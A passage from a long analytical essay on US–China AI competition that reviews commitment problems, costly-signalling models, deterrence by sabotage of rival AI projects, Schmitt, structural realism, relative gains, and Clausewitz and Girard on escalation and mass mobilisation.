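Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look for a form of agreement that depends less on trust between the two governments. According to Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are so alike that checking a treaty would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as special hardware or watermarks. Companies would have reasons to comply,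 because members could charge governments a premium and outsiders might lose access to valuable markets.

The threat of exclusion could make a company's promise believable, but it would do less to bind the United States or China, since the cartel would need both of them to enforce its rules. Marking military systems also would not slow the growth in AI capability that could shift power.

### Whether the leader can bind itself

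The side that expects to become stronger could try to reassure the other. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They model the problem as a game with three steps:

1. A, the future leader, is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It sends a signal of restraint that carries a cost *m*.
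2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*.
3. If B has waited, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it would be worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. It would cost B *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*.

Whether B can believe the signal depends on when A has to pay.

| Kind of cost | When A pays | Example | Can it hold back an aggressive A? |
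|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Yes, if *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models follow rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> |

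Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive A is as willing to pay them as a restrained one. An aggressive A has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, since it expects to dominate B afterwards, and it pays the same amount whether or not it does so. Both kinds of A will make a promise and keep it if the penalty for breaking it is large enough, so tying hands can reassure B without revealing which kind of A it faces.

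The promise also shows B which kind of government it is facing, but only in a special case. An aggressive A might fear a war now less than losing its unused advantage as B caught up. If the penalty for breaking its word were also large enough, A would refuse to make the promise, and the refusal would show B that A was aggressive.

The hard part is making the penalty for breaking a promise large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain by it. A state with a decisive advantage might not care much about its reputation abroad either. A third party could instead hold something the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest housing American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, where the United States could still use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy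 them. But if powerful AI made the United States far richer, a loss that looks huge today might seem trivial, and the country might be able to take the chips back by force.

An aggressive government can also replace a restrained one. If B relies on A's good intentions, it should wait only if the chance of such a change is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If losing its sovereignty would be ten times as bad for B as a preventive war, a chance above 10 per cent is enough to make it attack. A penalty of at least *V*<sub>D</sub> would also restrain the new government, unless it valued dominance more than its predecessor had assumed.

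These results look bleak partly because A is certain to gain its advantage in the game. As Patell and Guest stress, real adversaries would doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get there first, and whether it would want to use it against them. Suppose B gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. B then puts the chance of disaster at 12.5 per cent, just above the 10 per cent at which it would attack. A signal that lowered only the last estimate to 40 per cent would be enough to make B wait.

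Modest measures could matter in such a case. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Neither measure would bind a determined president for long, but they might sway a government that was close to undecided.

### Sabotage in place of promises

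*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on threats rather than promises. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to achieve dominance through AI, in order to deter the others from trying. The sabotage would range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

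The scheme appeals because nobody has to trust a future winner to be generous. In the three-period example, if sabotage kept A's chance of winning at 50 per cent, B could expect 90 from fighting later instead of 10, and would no longer need a war to protect itself. A would also have less reason to start a project it knew B would wreck.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the idea that deterrence can make a race to AGI safe. It argues that if the winner takes everything, each side has reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to get there first, even when both know the danger. A defender of sabotage can reply that the threat of sabotage is meant to stop anyone from getting there first. That reply works only if a rival can detect a dangerous project and disable it before it succeeds.

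A state would also find it hard to prove that it could carry out the threat. If it revealed how it had broken into a rival's data centre, the rival would fix the weakness, but if it revealed nothing, the rival might think it was bluffing. This is the problem of private information that Fearon describes, and it could lead one side to continue a project, wrongly believing that the other couldn't stop it.

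Both sides would also try to protect their own projects. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists ways to avert attacks on AGI development, including hardening data centres, hiding them and threatening to retaliate. Hardening and hiding would make sabotage less likely to work, but threatening retaliation is a weaker safeguard because the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish. This uncertainty makes sabotage more tempting, and it could also lead a state to retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

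Open strikes would be easier to trace and more dangerous. According to Patell and Guest, a government that feared for its country's survival might risk nuclear war to stop a rival. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will outlast AGI, governments have less reason to take that risk, and a threat to bomb data centres becomes harder to believe.

Supporters of the scheme answer that the alternative is worse. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that states might build trust by demonstrating restraint. But their own models partly support Hendrycks and Khoja, because they show that restraint becomes hard to demonstrate when the expected prize is very large.

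Deterrence by sabotage would also have to last as long as anyone could start a new project. According to Powell, peace can also fail when the cost of deterring a rival indefinitely exceeds the expected cost of eliminating the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Constant watching, hacking and rebuilding could put similar pressure on governments today.

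Even if states could sabotage each other's AI projects perfectly, they would still need to make promises. A threat changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival expects to be left alone when it complies. If China thought the United States would cripple its AI projects however limited they were, it would gain nothing by limiting them. Each side would have to say which projects it would tolerate, and the other would have to believe it.

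## The case that the rivalry is political and beyond rules

Threats and promises can restrain a rival only if it prefers some bargain to the contest. Two arguments suggest that the United States and China may not find such a bargain, whatever institutions they build. Schmitt argued that no rule can settle a conflict between enemy groups prepared to fight for their existence. Structural realists, a school of political scientists, argue that even states that bear each other no ill will compete, because no authority above them can protect them.

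### Friend and enemy

The best-known statement of the argument from enmity is Schmitt's *The Concept of the Political* (2007), a translation of a 1932 text. Schmitt thought that politics had its own distinction, between friend and enemy, just as morality distinguishes good from evil and economics distinguishes the profitable from the unprofitable. By an enemy he meant a group of people facing another group, with a real possibility that the two will fight and kill each other.

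An enemy in Schmitt's sense need not be wicked, and its members need not hate anyone. It may even be a good trading partner, so the large trade between the United States and China is not evidence against their being enemies. Any disagreement, whether about religion, money or morals, becomes political once it is strong enough to divide people into groups that would fight. Schmitt did not think war was desirable or that two nations must remain enemies forever, and he allowed that avoiding war might be the sensible policy.

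Carl Schmitt thought that neither a general rule nor a neutral third party could decide a political conflict, because only the people involved can judge whether the other side means to destroy their way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt* compares this to self-defence, where someone who believes he is under attack cannot let another person decide whether the danger is real.

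Schmitt's example was the Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. They kept exceptions for self-defence and for breaches of the pact, and each state decided for itself whether an exception applied. Schmitt concluded that the exceptions gave the pact its real content. A treaty limiting AI could have the same weakness. An inspector might count the chips in a data centre, but the government that owns it would still decide whether it needed more chips to survive.

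Schmitt's reasoning suggests that a stronger enforcer would not solve this. He argued that whoever protects a people ends up ruling it and choosing its enemies. On that view, a world authority able to overrule both Washington and Beijing on AI would be a new sovereign, and each government would want to know who controlled it.

He was just as suspicious of appeals to the common good of humanity. He warned that a state that claims to fight for humanity casts its opponent as an enemy of humanity and can then treat it without any restraint. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes similarly distrust American calls for a slowdown.

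### Whether safety can be neutral ground

Many proposals for cooperation start with technical work on safety, because engineers in both countries can agree on it without settling political disputes. Schmitt attacked this kind of hope for neutral ground in a 1929 lecture, *The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations*. He argued that Europeans had spent four centuries looking for a subject they would not fight over. After the religious wars they turned from theology to metaphysics, then to morality, and then to economics. Each new subject seemed neutral at first but became another source of conflict.

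By the 1920s people were putting the same hope in technology, because technical problems have answers that anyone can check and a postal service will deliver any parcel, whatever is inside. Schmitt replied that because technology serves everyone, every side can use it as a weapon, so it is not neutral. According to a commentary from Telos Press, a tool cannot be separated from the politics, ethics and economics of the people who use it, and people believe otherwise because they need reassurance.

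This is a difficulty for AI safety because a method that makes a model follow its owner's instructions more reliably also makes a military model more useful to the army that owns it. But Schmitt's argument shows only that technology cannot make a conflict disappear. Two enemies could both benefit from a method that stops their systems from acting without orders, even if it also made each a little more dangerous to the other.

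### Why competitors are not yet enemies

Schmitt's argument applies more directly to states than to companies. In economics, he wrote, there are only competitors. A company can ruin a rival, but it cannot ask its employees to die for its market share, and he thought any attempt to justify such a demand would be "sinister and crazy". OpenAI and Anthropic may compete fiercely without being enemies in his sense. His account allows a regulator or court to settle disputes between them, because both are subject to a state that can enforce the decision.

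But economic power can become political. Schmitt thought this would happen if an industrial firm or a trade union could forbid its members to take part in a war. If it could stop its government from fighting but could not or would not take over the decision itself, the state would no longer be a single political unit. An AI company might one day come close to having this power if an army could not do without its models. Without such power, a company takes part in political enmity mainly by siding with its own government.

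### What Schmitt did with the idea

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. According to *Carl Schmitt*, he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and worked to remove Jewish influence from German legal scholarship. Academic competitors forced him out of his position of power in 1936. He never repented and did not return to a university post after the war.

Scholars disagree about how far this discredits his theory. Joseph Bendersky and George Schwab attribute his Nazism largely to ambition and, like other sympathetic readers, treat his earlier work as separable from it. David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman argue that his hostility to liberalism and his antisemitism prepared him for Nazism. Many of his critics still study him because they think he found real weaknesses in liberal thought.

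The connection is partly visible in the book itself. Schmitt held that in a crisis a state must also decide who its enemies at home are. On the encyclopedia entry's reading, he called for a ruler who makes the people uniform by suppressing or expelling those who do not belong. Someone can use his account of conflict between states without accepting this. But because he rejected any outside standard, his theory gives no grounds for saying that a government has chosen the wrong enemy.

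The entry also finds a flaw in the comparison with self-defence. A person under attack may die, but a political community can cease to exist while all its members survive. When its leaders name an enemy, they partly decide what the community is and which of its features are worth killing for. An American president who calls Chinese AI a threat to the American way of life is partly defining that way of life as well as reporting a danger, and the same is true of a Chinese leader who makes the equivalent claim about American AI. If people help create enmity in this way, they may also be able to end it.

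### Rules that enemies can keep

Schmitt himself described a long period in which enemies followed rules. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), he argued that European states after the wars of religion came to regard each other as lawful enemies. They could fight without treating each other as criminals, make peace afterwards and respect the rights of neutrals. He thought this order limited war for about two centuries, until the First World War and the later effort to outlaw aggressive war destroyed it.

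The order was less humane than this makes it sound. It applied among European states, which treated much of the rest of the world as open to conquest. It also did not protect Poland, which its neighbours divided among themselves in the eighteenth century. Schmitt had a motive for praising the order, since the encyclopedia entry suggests that he first turned to international law to justify Nazi expansion.

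Even so, his history weakens the claim that enmity is beyond all rules. Rules can limit what enemies do to each other even when they can't settle which side is right or whether the two should be enemies. Two governments that remained enemies could agree to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or to warn each other of accidents. These measures would not slow the race, but they would make it less likely to end in war.

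In *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt* (1999), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe asks whether liberal democrats can learn from Schmitt's critique of liberalism. In later books, including *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and *On the Political* (2005), she agrees with Schmitt that politics will always involve conflict between groups. But she thinks institutions can turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who accept each other's right to exist and compete within common rules.

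Mouffe's model comes from democratic politics, where opposing parties share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. The American and Chinese governments share no such commitment. For world politics, she therefore recommends several regional powers, each with its own institutions and none claiming to speak for everyone. Applied to AI, this would mean neither country tried to write the rules for the whole world. But each would have to believe that the other had given up trying, which is again the commitment problem.

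### Rivalry without hatred

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, reaches a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming any enmity. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he starts from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is every great power's main goal.
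5. Great powers think strategically about how to survive.

None of these makes a state aggressive on its own, but Mearsheimer argues that together they give every great power a reason to fear the others, because nobody may be willing to help a state that is attacked. A state is safest when it is much stronger than any rival. Since no state knows how much strength it will need in ten or twenty years, each takes more whenever it can do so without too much risk or expense. Mearsheimer calls this a tragedy because states that want only to be safe end up competing as if they wanted to conquer.

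Jervis starts from the same fear but thinks states can reduce it when defence is easier than attack. Mearsheimer thinks they can do far less to reduce it. His theory fits Qian's report that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead over China would be enough. The theory also implies that a democratic China would worry the United States just as much, because democracies want security too.

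The argument's weakest step is the claim that uncertainty leads to fear. A government that cannot be sure of a neighbour's intentions may still think an attack very unlikely. Britain and France could devastate each other with nuclear weapons, yet neither arms against the other. Mearsheimer answers that American protection has kept the peace in western Europe. That may be so, but it is hard to believe that British leaders would begin to fear a French attack as soon as the Americans left.

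Mearsheimer's assumption that states want to survive can also support restraint. A government that believed unsafe AI threatened its survival more than its rival did would have a reason to slow down, unless someone else would then build the unsafe AI anyway. The theory therefore predicts a race only when governments fear their rivals more than the technology, or think that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

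### How much a rival's gains matter

Joseph Grieco, another realist, explains why states may refuse agreements that would benefit them. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), he criticised scholars who thought that the main obstacle to cooperation was cheating. Even if nobody cheats, he argued, a state will worry that its partner is gaining more, because today's partner may use its new strength in a future war. He expressed this as

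*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them. The value of *k* is higher for a long-standing enemy than for an ally, and higher in military matters than in trade.

Suppose an agreement would bring the United States a gain of 4 and China a gain of 6. In Grieco's formula, its value to the United States is 4 − 2*k*, so the United States would accept it at *k* = 1 and refuse it at *k* = 3, although the gain is 4 in both cases. An agreement that gave each side 5 would be worth 5 to both at any *k*. Under this formula, two states can always gain from a perfectly balanced deal, because the corresponding weight *w* stays below 1.

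A high *k* leaves almost no room for error. At *k* = 10, a state will refuse any agreement in which its partner gains over 10 per cent more than it does. Nobody can measure the benefits of an AI pause that precisely. A pause might help the United States by preserving its lead, or help China by giving it time to build better chips. If each government suspected that the other would gain more, both could refuse a fair agreement.

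Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this fear matters much less when there are many states. To see why, suppose two states each gain 1 from an agreement, the rest gain nothing, and each state compares its gain with the average gain of all other states.

| Number of states | Average gain of the others | A partner's relative gain |
|---|---|---|
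| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If there are only two states, neither gets ahead of anyone by cooperating. But if two of eleven states cooperate, both get ahead of the other nine, so even a state that cares only about relative gains has reason to cooperate.

This helps less with AI than with trade. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on American and Chinese leadership in AI, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories working on frontier models. That is close to the two-state case, in which Snidal agrees that relative gains matter most. His argument also assumes that cooperation makes the partners stronger. A pause slows both partners, so they may lose more ground as the number of capable outsiders grows. The argument applies better to Ferguson's proposal to keep others from getting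 powerful models, which would leave both countries ahead of everyone else.

Powell replied differently in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), arguing that states worry about relative gains when a rival could use them to win a war at an acceptable cost. When war is too costly to be worth starting, states can accept agreements that help a rival more than themselves. If nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, as Fearon expects, a gap in AI capability would not necessarily make every bargain too dangerous. Grieco's *k* would then depend on the military balance, which governments can change.

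### The claim that democracies must lead

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that democratic governments should set the rules for AI because authoritarian ones would use it to entrench their power. It says that dictators have until now needed many people to watch and punish their subjects, and that powerful AI could do much of that work and allow repression on a far greater scale.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match that year's advances until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set standards, and the United States has more influence over Beijing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world. Anthropic wants the American government to bring about the first scenario,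 partly by tightening controls on advanced chips.

Anthropic says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest over who shapes "the values, rules, and norms of an AI-enabled future". If the two sides are competing to set the rules, neither can easily accept the other's rules as a neutral way to settle the contest. Schmitt made much the same point about law when he argued that the rule of a higher law meant in practice the rule of those who decide what it says.

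But Anthropic does not call the rivalry irreducible. It hopes for peaceful relations with China and supports safety discussions with Chinese experts, which it thinks will go best if the United States has a large lead. It also argues that when laboratories are closely matched, companies feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. This reason for wanting a lead comes from the structure of the race rather than from enmity, so it would apply to two democracies as well.

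Anthropic adds evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests. An American government centre found that, under a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. These findings are reasons for concern about Chinese models, but they do not show that authoritarian rule is the cause, because companies that are behind may neglect safety to catch up. Anthropic also competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends.

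Critics of this position object that how a government treats its own citizens does not show whether it threatens other countries. China's citizens would be the main victims of AI surveillance in China, while the danger to Americans depends on whether China is aggressive beyond its borders. A dictatorship may be more cautious about starting wars than a democracy. The critics add that treating China as a threat because it is authoritarian could worsen the security dilemma.

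Some of what Anthropic says meets this objection. It accuses China of hacking foreign companies and governments, selling surveillance technology to other autocrats and preparing its army to use AI. If true, these claims about China's conduct abroad give other countries reason to worry, but they support a narrower conclusion. China can change its conduct without changing its form of government, and other governments can bargain with it over hacking or military uses of AI without asking the Communist Party to give up power. A demand that the party never lead in AI, because of the kind of regime it runs, leaves much less to bargain about.

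### What would count against irreducible enmity

Schmitt's theory is hard to test because so little could contradict it. A long peace does not refute it, since enmity as he defines it requires only that war remain possible. If pacifists fought a war to end all wars, Schmitt would say they had acted politically and confirmed his view. If two enemies became friends, he could reply that he had never called enmity permanent. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and no longer prepare to fight each other, but a follower of Schmitt can say that a common fear of the Soviet Union put them on the same side.

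A fairer test of the claim that no third party can settle such a conflict is whether governments ever let someone else decide a question they consider vital. If the United States or China stopped a major AI project because an inspector ruled against it, even though the government disagreed, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Accepting a ruling on a minor project would be much weaker evidence.

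A great power that passed up an affordable chance to get further ahead would be evidence against Mearsheimer's theory. China's nuclear policy provides some evidence of this kind. For decades China kept an arsenal far smaller than the American one, apparently because it thought a modest force was enough to deter an attack. Its more recent build-up fits the theory better. In AI, it would count against the theory if the American government knew it could safely double its lead and chose not to.

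The absence of an agreement on AI proves very little, because distrust, weak enforcement and enmity would each produce it. To identify enmity as the cause, we would need to see a government reject an agreement that benefited both sides about equally and let them check compliance and punish cheating in time. If that government also admitted that the agreement would make it safer, its refusal would show that it cared more about its rival's loss than its own gain. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet been offered such an agreement.

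## Escalation, imitation and mass mobilisation in Clausewitz and Girard

If racing itself creates hostility, institutions that could have stopped a race early on may fail to stop it later. This idea combines the work of Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, and Girard, a French-born literary critic and anthropologist who reinterpreted Clausewitz nearly two centuries later.

### How war drives itself to extremes

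Clausewitz, in *On War*, which appeared in 1832 after his death, compares war to a match between two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. He first asks what would happen if nothing outside the fight limited it. Each side would then push the other to an extreme through what he calls three reciprocal actions:

1. A side that uses force without restraint will beat one that holds back, so each has to match the other's violence.
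2. An enemy who can still fight may yet win and dictate terms, so each side has to aim at disarming the other completely.
3. Each side estimates the other's strength, which is its means multiplied by its will, and tries to exceed it. The other side does the same, so both keep increasing their efforts.

An AI race has counterparts to all three. A company that skips a month of safety tests can release its model before a rival that runs them. A government that is slightly ahead has reason to want a lead its rival can't close, and each side's chip purchases give the other a reason to buy more. Clausewitz thought a state could roughly count an enemy's means but had to guess at its will from its motives. Anyone inspecting AI projects would have the same difficulty, since it is easier to count data centres than to judge a government's determination.

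None of this requires hatred. Clausewitz distinguished hostile intentions from hostile feelings and thought that states could fight with little hostile feeling. But he added that even a war begun without passion stirs it up, and more so the longer the war lasts and the more is at stake. In the terms used here, *w* can start near zero and rise.

### What holds real war back

Clausewitz thought real wars would reach the extreme only under three conditions. The war would have to break out suddenly, unconnected to the two states' earlier relations. A single blow, or several at once, would have to decide it. And the result would have to be final, whatever political situation followed.

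Real wars don't meet these conditions. Governments know something of each other and can judge what a rival will do tomorrow from what it does today. They can't use all their strength at once, because fortresses, populations and allies contribute only over time. A defeated state often regards its defeat as a temporary harm that later alliances may repair.

The reciprocal action that drives escalation can also lead both sides to restrain themselves. People dislike making enormous efforts, so a government that expects a second chance tends to hold something back. Clausewitz observed that whatever one side leaves undone out of weakness gives the other a real reason to limit its own efforts.

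Clausewitz explained the long pauses in most wars mainly by the strength of defence. A commander who would do better to fight now than later may still be too weak to leave a defensive position. Poor information also causes delay, since commanders usually overestimate the enemy and wait. These pauses give governments time to correct mistakes. Chance and friction, his word for the many small difficulties that make simple things hard in war, also keep events from following any strict logic.

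Policy is the most important limit on escalation in Clausewitz's account, because real wars last long enough for a government to guide them. He rejected as radically false the idea that war obeys only its own logic, like a mine that nobody can redirect once it explodes. A government's aims also affect how hard both sides fight. The less it demands, the less the enemy will resist, and the less effort it needs. This is what Clausewitz meant when he described war as a continuation of policy by other means.

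These brakes may be weaker in an AI race. Clausewitz's three conditions for extreme war closely resemble what people fear from superintelligence, which might arrive suddenly, give its owner victory in one stroke and leave the loser no way to recover. The brakes would still work if nuclear deterrence survived AI, as Fearon expects, and governments believed it would.

Poor information, which can slow a war, may speed up an AI race. A general who overestimates the enemy can stay behind his defences, but a company that overestimates a competitor's progress has no such position to wait in, so it is likely to work faster.

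### Girard's account of rivalry

In *Battling to the End*, a book of conversations first published in French in 2007, Girard argues that political institutions can no longer contain escalation. His argument starts from the claim that people learn what to want by copying others, and that the person they copy then stands between them and what they want. Genealogies of Modernity's *René Girard, Modernity, Apocalypse, Part I* describes this person as a model who becomes an obstacle and a rival. Copying can run both ways, since a person may value a possession more when he sees someone else reaching for it.

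As the conflict grows, the rivals pay more attention to each other and less to what they first wanted. Haven, in *NBCC Featured Review*, illustrates this with the Laurel and Hardy film *Big Business*, in which two men selling Christmas trees fight with a homeowner. The fight begins with blows to the head and ends with a wrecked house and an exploded car, and the three men grow more alike as their violence loses any purpose. In an interview with Haven (2009), *Christianity Will Be Victorious, But Only In Defeat*, Girard said that in serious conflicts too, "far from becoming sharper, differences melt away".

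Girard thought early societies had ended such crises by uniting against a scapegoat, a victim whom everyone wrongly blamed for the disorder. Killing the victim restored peace, and religions repeated the killing in ritual sacrifices. This worked only as long as people believed the victim was guilty. In *On War and Apocalypse*, a First Things essay adapted from the book, Girard argues that the Gospels destroyed this belief by showing that the victim was innocent. People became freer and more inventive, but lost their main protection against their own violence.

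War had once been part of that protection, because its rules and rituals gave violence an outlet and limited it. Girard thought this ended with the French Revolution, and that politics has since followed violence instead of directing it. He did not expect treaties to change this. He wanted people to give up retaliation altogether, but doubted that they would.

Much of this depends on a Christian interpretation of history that non-Christian readers have no reason to share. But they can accept Girard's claims about rivals without accepting his claims about the Gospels, and they can test the claims about rivals against the history of war.

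### Aron's Clausewitz and Girard's

Girard wrote partly against the French sociologist Raymond Aron, whose large 1976 study of Clausewitz appeared in English as *Clausewitz: Philosopher of War* (Aron (1983)). According to *XXIst Century's Clausewitz in France* (Coutau-Bégarie (2011)), Aron judged the whole of *On War* by its sentence about war as the continuation of policy, and used that sentence to clear Clausewitz of the British writer Basil Liddell Hart's charge that he had prepared the way for total war.

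Aron and Girard both thought the opening chapter differed from the rest of *On War*. Aron took it as Clausewitz's most mature thinking and believed he would have revised the rest to match it had he lived. Girard saw it as a flash of insight into escalation, which Clausewitz then hid behind hundreds of pages of strategy. He also thought Aron had glimpsed the same danger but persuaded himself that deterrence would always prevail. Aron had some reason for hope because he was writing during the Cold War, a context that *Da Stendhal a Clausewitz, attraverso Aron* (Tesini, 2022) stresses.

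Girard's is the weaker interpretation of Clausewitz. Coutau-Bégarie admires its power but asks why a man frightened by his own insight would not simply have removed the passage. Clausewitz worked out the argument of the opening chapter late in life, as Honig points out in *The Idea of Total War*, so most of *On War* can hardly be an attempt to hide it. The chapter also discusses the limits on escalation at far greater length than escalation itself.

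Aron's interpretation has difficulties too. The German professor Hepp accused him of emasculating Clausewitz, who had defended Prussian militarism in 1812. De Warren (2018) thinks the different definitions of war in *On War* belong to one system, and opposes Aron's attempt to separate them. Honig argues that Clausewitz never satisfactorily explained how a change in political aims should affect the military aim of destroying the enemy's army.

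Even if policy governs war, it may not restrain it. Clausewitz thought a war of annihilation could be as political as a minor one, because great motives produce great efforts. In March 1941 Hitler told some 200 generals that the coming war with the Soviet Union would be a war of annihilation. He set this aim before the invasion began, not after losing control of an escalating conflict. This counts against Girard's view that violence escapes political control, but also against the expectation that political control brings moderation. A government with full control of its AI companies could likewise order them to slow down or to go faster.

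### From the levée en masse to total mobilisation

Girard's argument draws on the long conflict between France and Prussia, later Germany. In March 1793 revolutionary France lost the battle of Neerwinden and feared invasion. On 23 August its parliament, the National Convention, decreed a levée en masse, a mobilisation of the whole people. Young men were to fight, married men to make weapons, women to sew tents and children to shred old linen. Old men were to be carried to public squares to preach hatred of kings. According to Caiani's *Levée en Masse*, the Convention wanted 750,000 soldiers and raised roughly 600,000, though historians dispute the number. Annual conscription followed only in 1798.

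Napoleon inherited this system and used it to crush Prussia in 1806. Two years later he limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men. Reformers including Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau rebuilt it, and in 1813 the king appealed directly to his subjects to fight France. The state raised a militia, the Landwehr, alongside the regular army. A law of September 1814 made military service universal. Fandom's *Royal Prussian Army of the Napoleonic Wars* puts the resulting strength at 136,000 regular soldiers and 163,000 militiamen.

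The Prussian king had thus adopted many of the methods of a revolution that wanted to abolish kings. Clausewitz hated Napoleon as his country's enemy and, in Girard's view, loved him for restoring war to its former glory. Few historical cases better fit the theory that rivals copy each other and grow alike.

But much of the copying looks like ordinary learning. *Battle of Jena* (Soefje, 2025) describes Prussian officers studying France's wars during the eleven years of peace before 1806, so the learning began before France humiliated them. Caiani also stresses that each state changed the idea to suit itself. When Tsar Alexander I called on all Russians to resist Napoleon in 1812, he asked them to defend Orthodox Christianity, which the French revolutionaries would have found absurd.

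In the war of 1870, Prussia and its German allies called up about 1.2 million men and this time defeated France, taking Alsace and much of Lorraine. French schoolbooks then held up the levée of 1793 as an example for the future, and a law of 1905 removed the last exemptions from military service. By 1914 France and Germany could each mobilise between three and four million men within weeks.

The table compares the sizes of some of these armies with rough population figures. The Prussian army sizes for 1806 and 1815 come from *Prussian Army of the Napoleonic Wars* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

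| Year | Army | Men | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1793 | France | 600,000 | 2% |
| 1806 | Prussia | 240,000 | 2% |
| 1813 | Prussia, with militia | 280,000 | 6% |
| 1815 | Prussia | 358,000 | 3% |
| 1870 | Prussia and its German allies | 1.2 million | 3% |
| 1914 | Germany, on mobilisation | 3.8 million | 6% |

The number of soldiers rose enormously, but much of the increase came from population growth and the union of the German states. The army Germany mobilised in 1914 was no larger a share of its population than the army Prussia raised in 1813 after losing half its territory. Mobilisation rose during wars and fell back after them, which fits Clausewitz better than a continuous trend would. The First World War then exceeded all of these earlier efforts. Germany called up at least 11 million men before it ended, about a sixth of its population.

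That war also absorbed the civilian economy. *Fighting "this nation of liars to the very end"* (2012) contrasts the war of 1870 with a later one that brought bread coupons and depended on factories. The German writer Ernst Jünger, who had fought in the trenches, called modern war a "gigantic work process" in his essay *Total Mobilization* (1930), quoted in The Disorder of Things' *Ernst Jünger on Total Mobilisation in the Age of the Worker* (2013). Other armies behind the front made weapons, moved goods and produced food, and by the end even a woman sewing at home was contributing indirectly to the fighting.

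Jünger's essay is a closer parallel to an AI race than Clausewitz's battles are, because a data centre, like a tractor factory, can serve both the civilian economy and the army. But he was partly promoting what he described. The Disorder of Things finds obvious points of agreement between Jünger's interwar writings and fascist ideology, though he rejected the Nazi Party's advances. Erich Ludendorff, who had largely directed Germany's war effort, went further in 1935, arguing that total war should directly target the enemy's people.

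Honig uses Ludendorff to question whether total war was a natural necessity. He thinks ideas like Ludendorff's helped determine how states fought. The pressure on states to match each other's mobilisation also had limits. In October 1918 the German High Command considered calling on the whole people to fight on, as France had done in 1793, but nothing came of it. If officials now believe that an AI race must absorb their whole economy, that belief may cause some of the mobilisation that they attribute to the technology.

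### Two rivalries that stopped

The peace after 1815 is hard to reconcile with a law of escalation. France had fought most of Europe for over twenty years, with larger armies than any earlier French government had raised. Yet the victors left it a great power, ended their occupation in 1818 and included it in their regular consultations. The great powers did not fight one another again until the Crimean War, nearly forty years after Waterloo, and France and Prussia stayed at peace for 55 years. Institutions contained violence just after the period when Girard thought they could no longer do so.

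A defender of Girard can reply that the rivalry was only dormant. Many monarchs kept armies based partly on conscription, and a passage reproduced by Shaplin (2021) describes the defeat of 1806 as the start of a German resentment that lasted 140 years. But a resentment that lasts through 55 years of peace cannot by itself explain why war came in 1870 or 1914. The choices of governments are the obvious candidate to explain the timing.

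After 1945 the rivalry between France and Germany ended. In 1950 France proposed placing both countries' coal and steel under a common authority, and six states agreed to do so the following year. Rearmament required coal and steel, so the arrangement let each country see and limit what the other could build. A treaty of friendship followed in 1963. Jünger had come to a similar hope during the war, and in *The Peace* he looked to a common European effort to save Germany.

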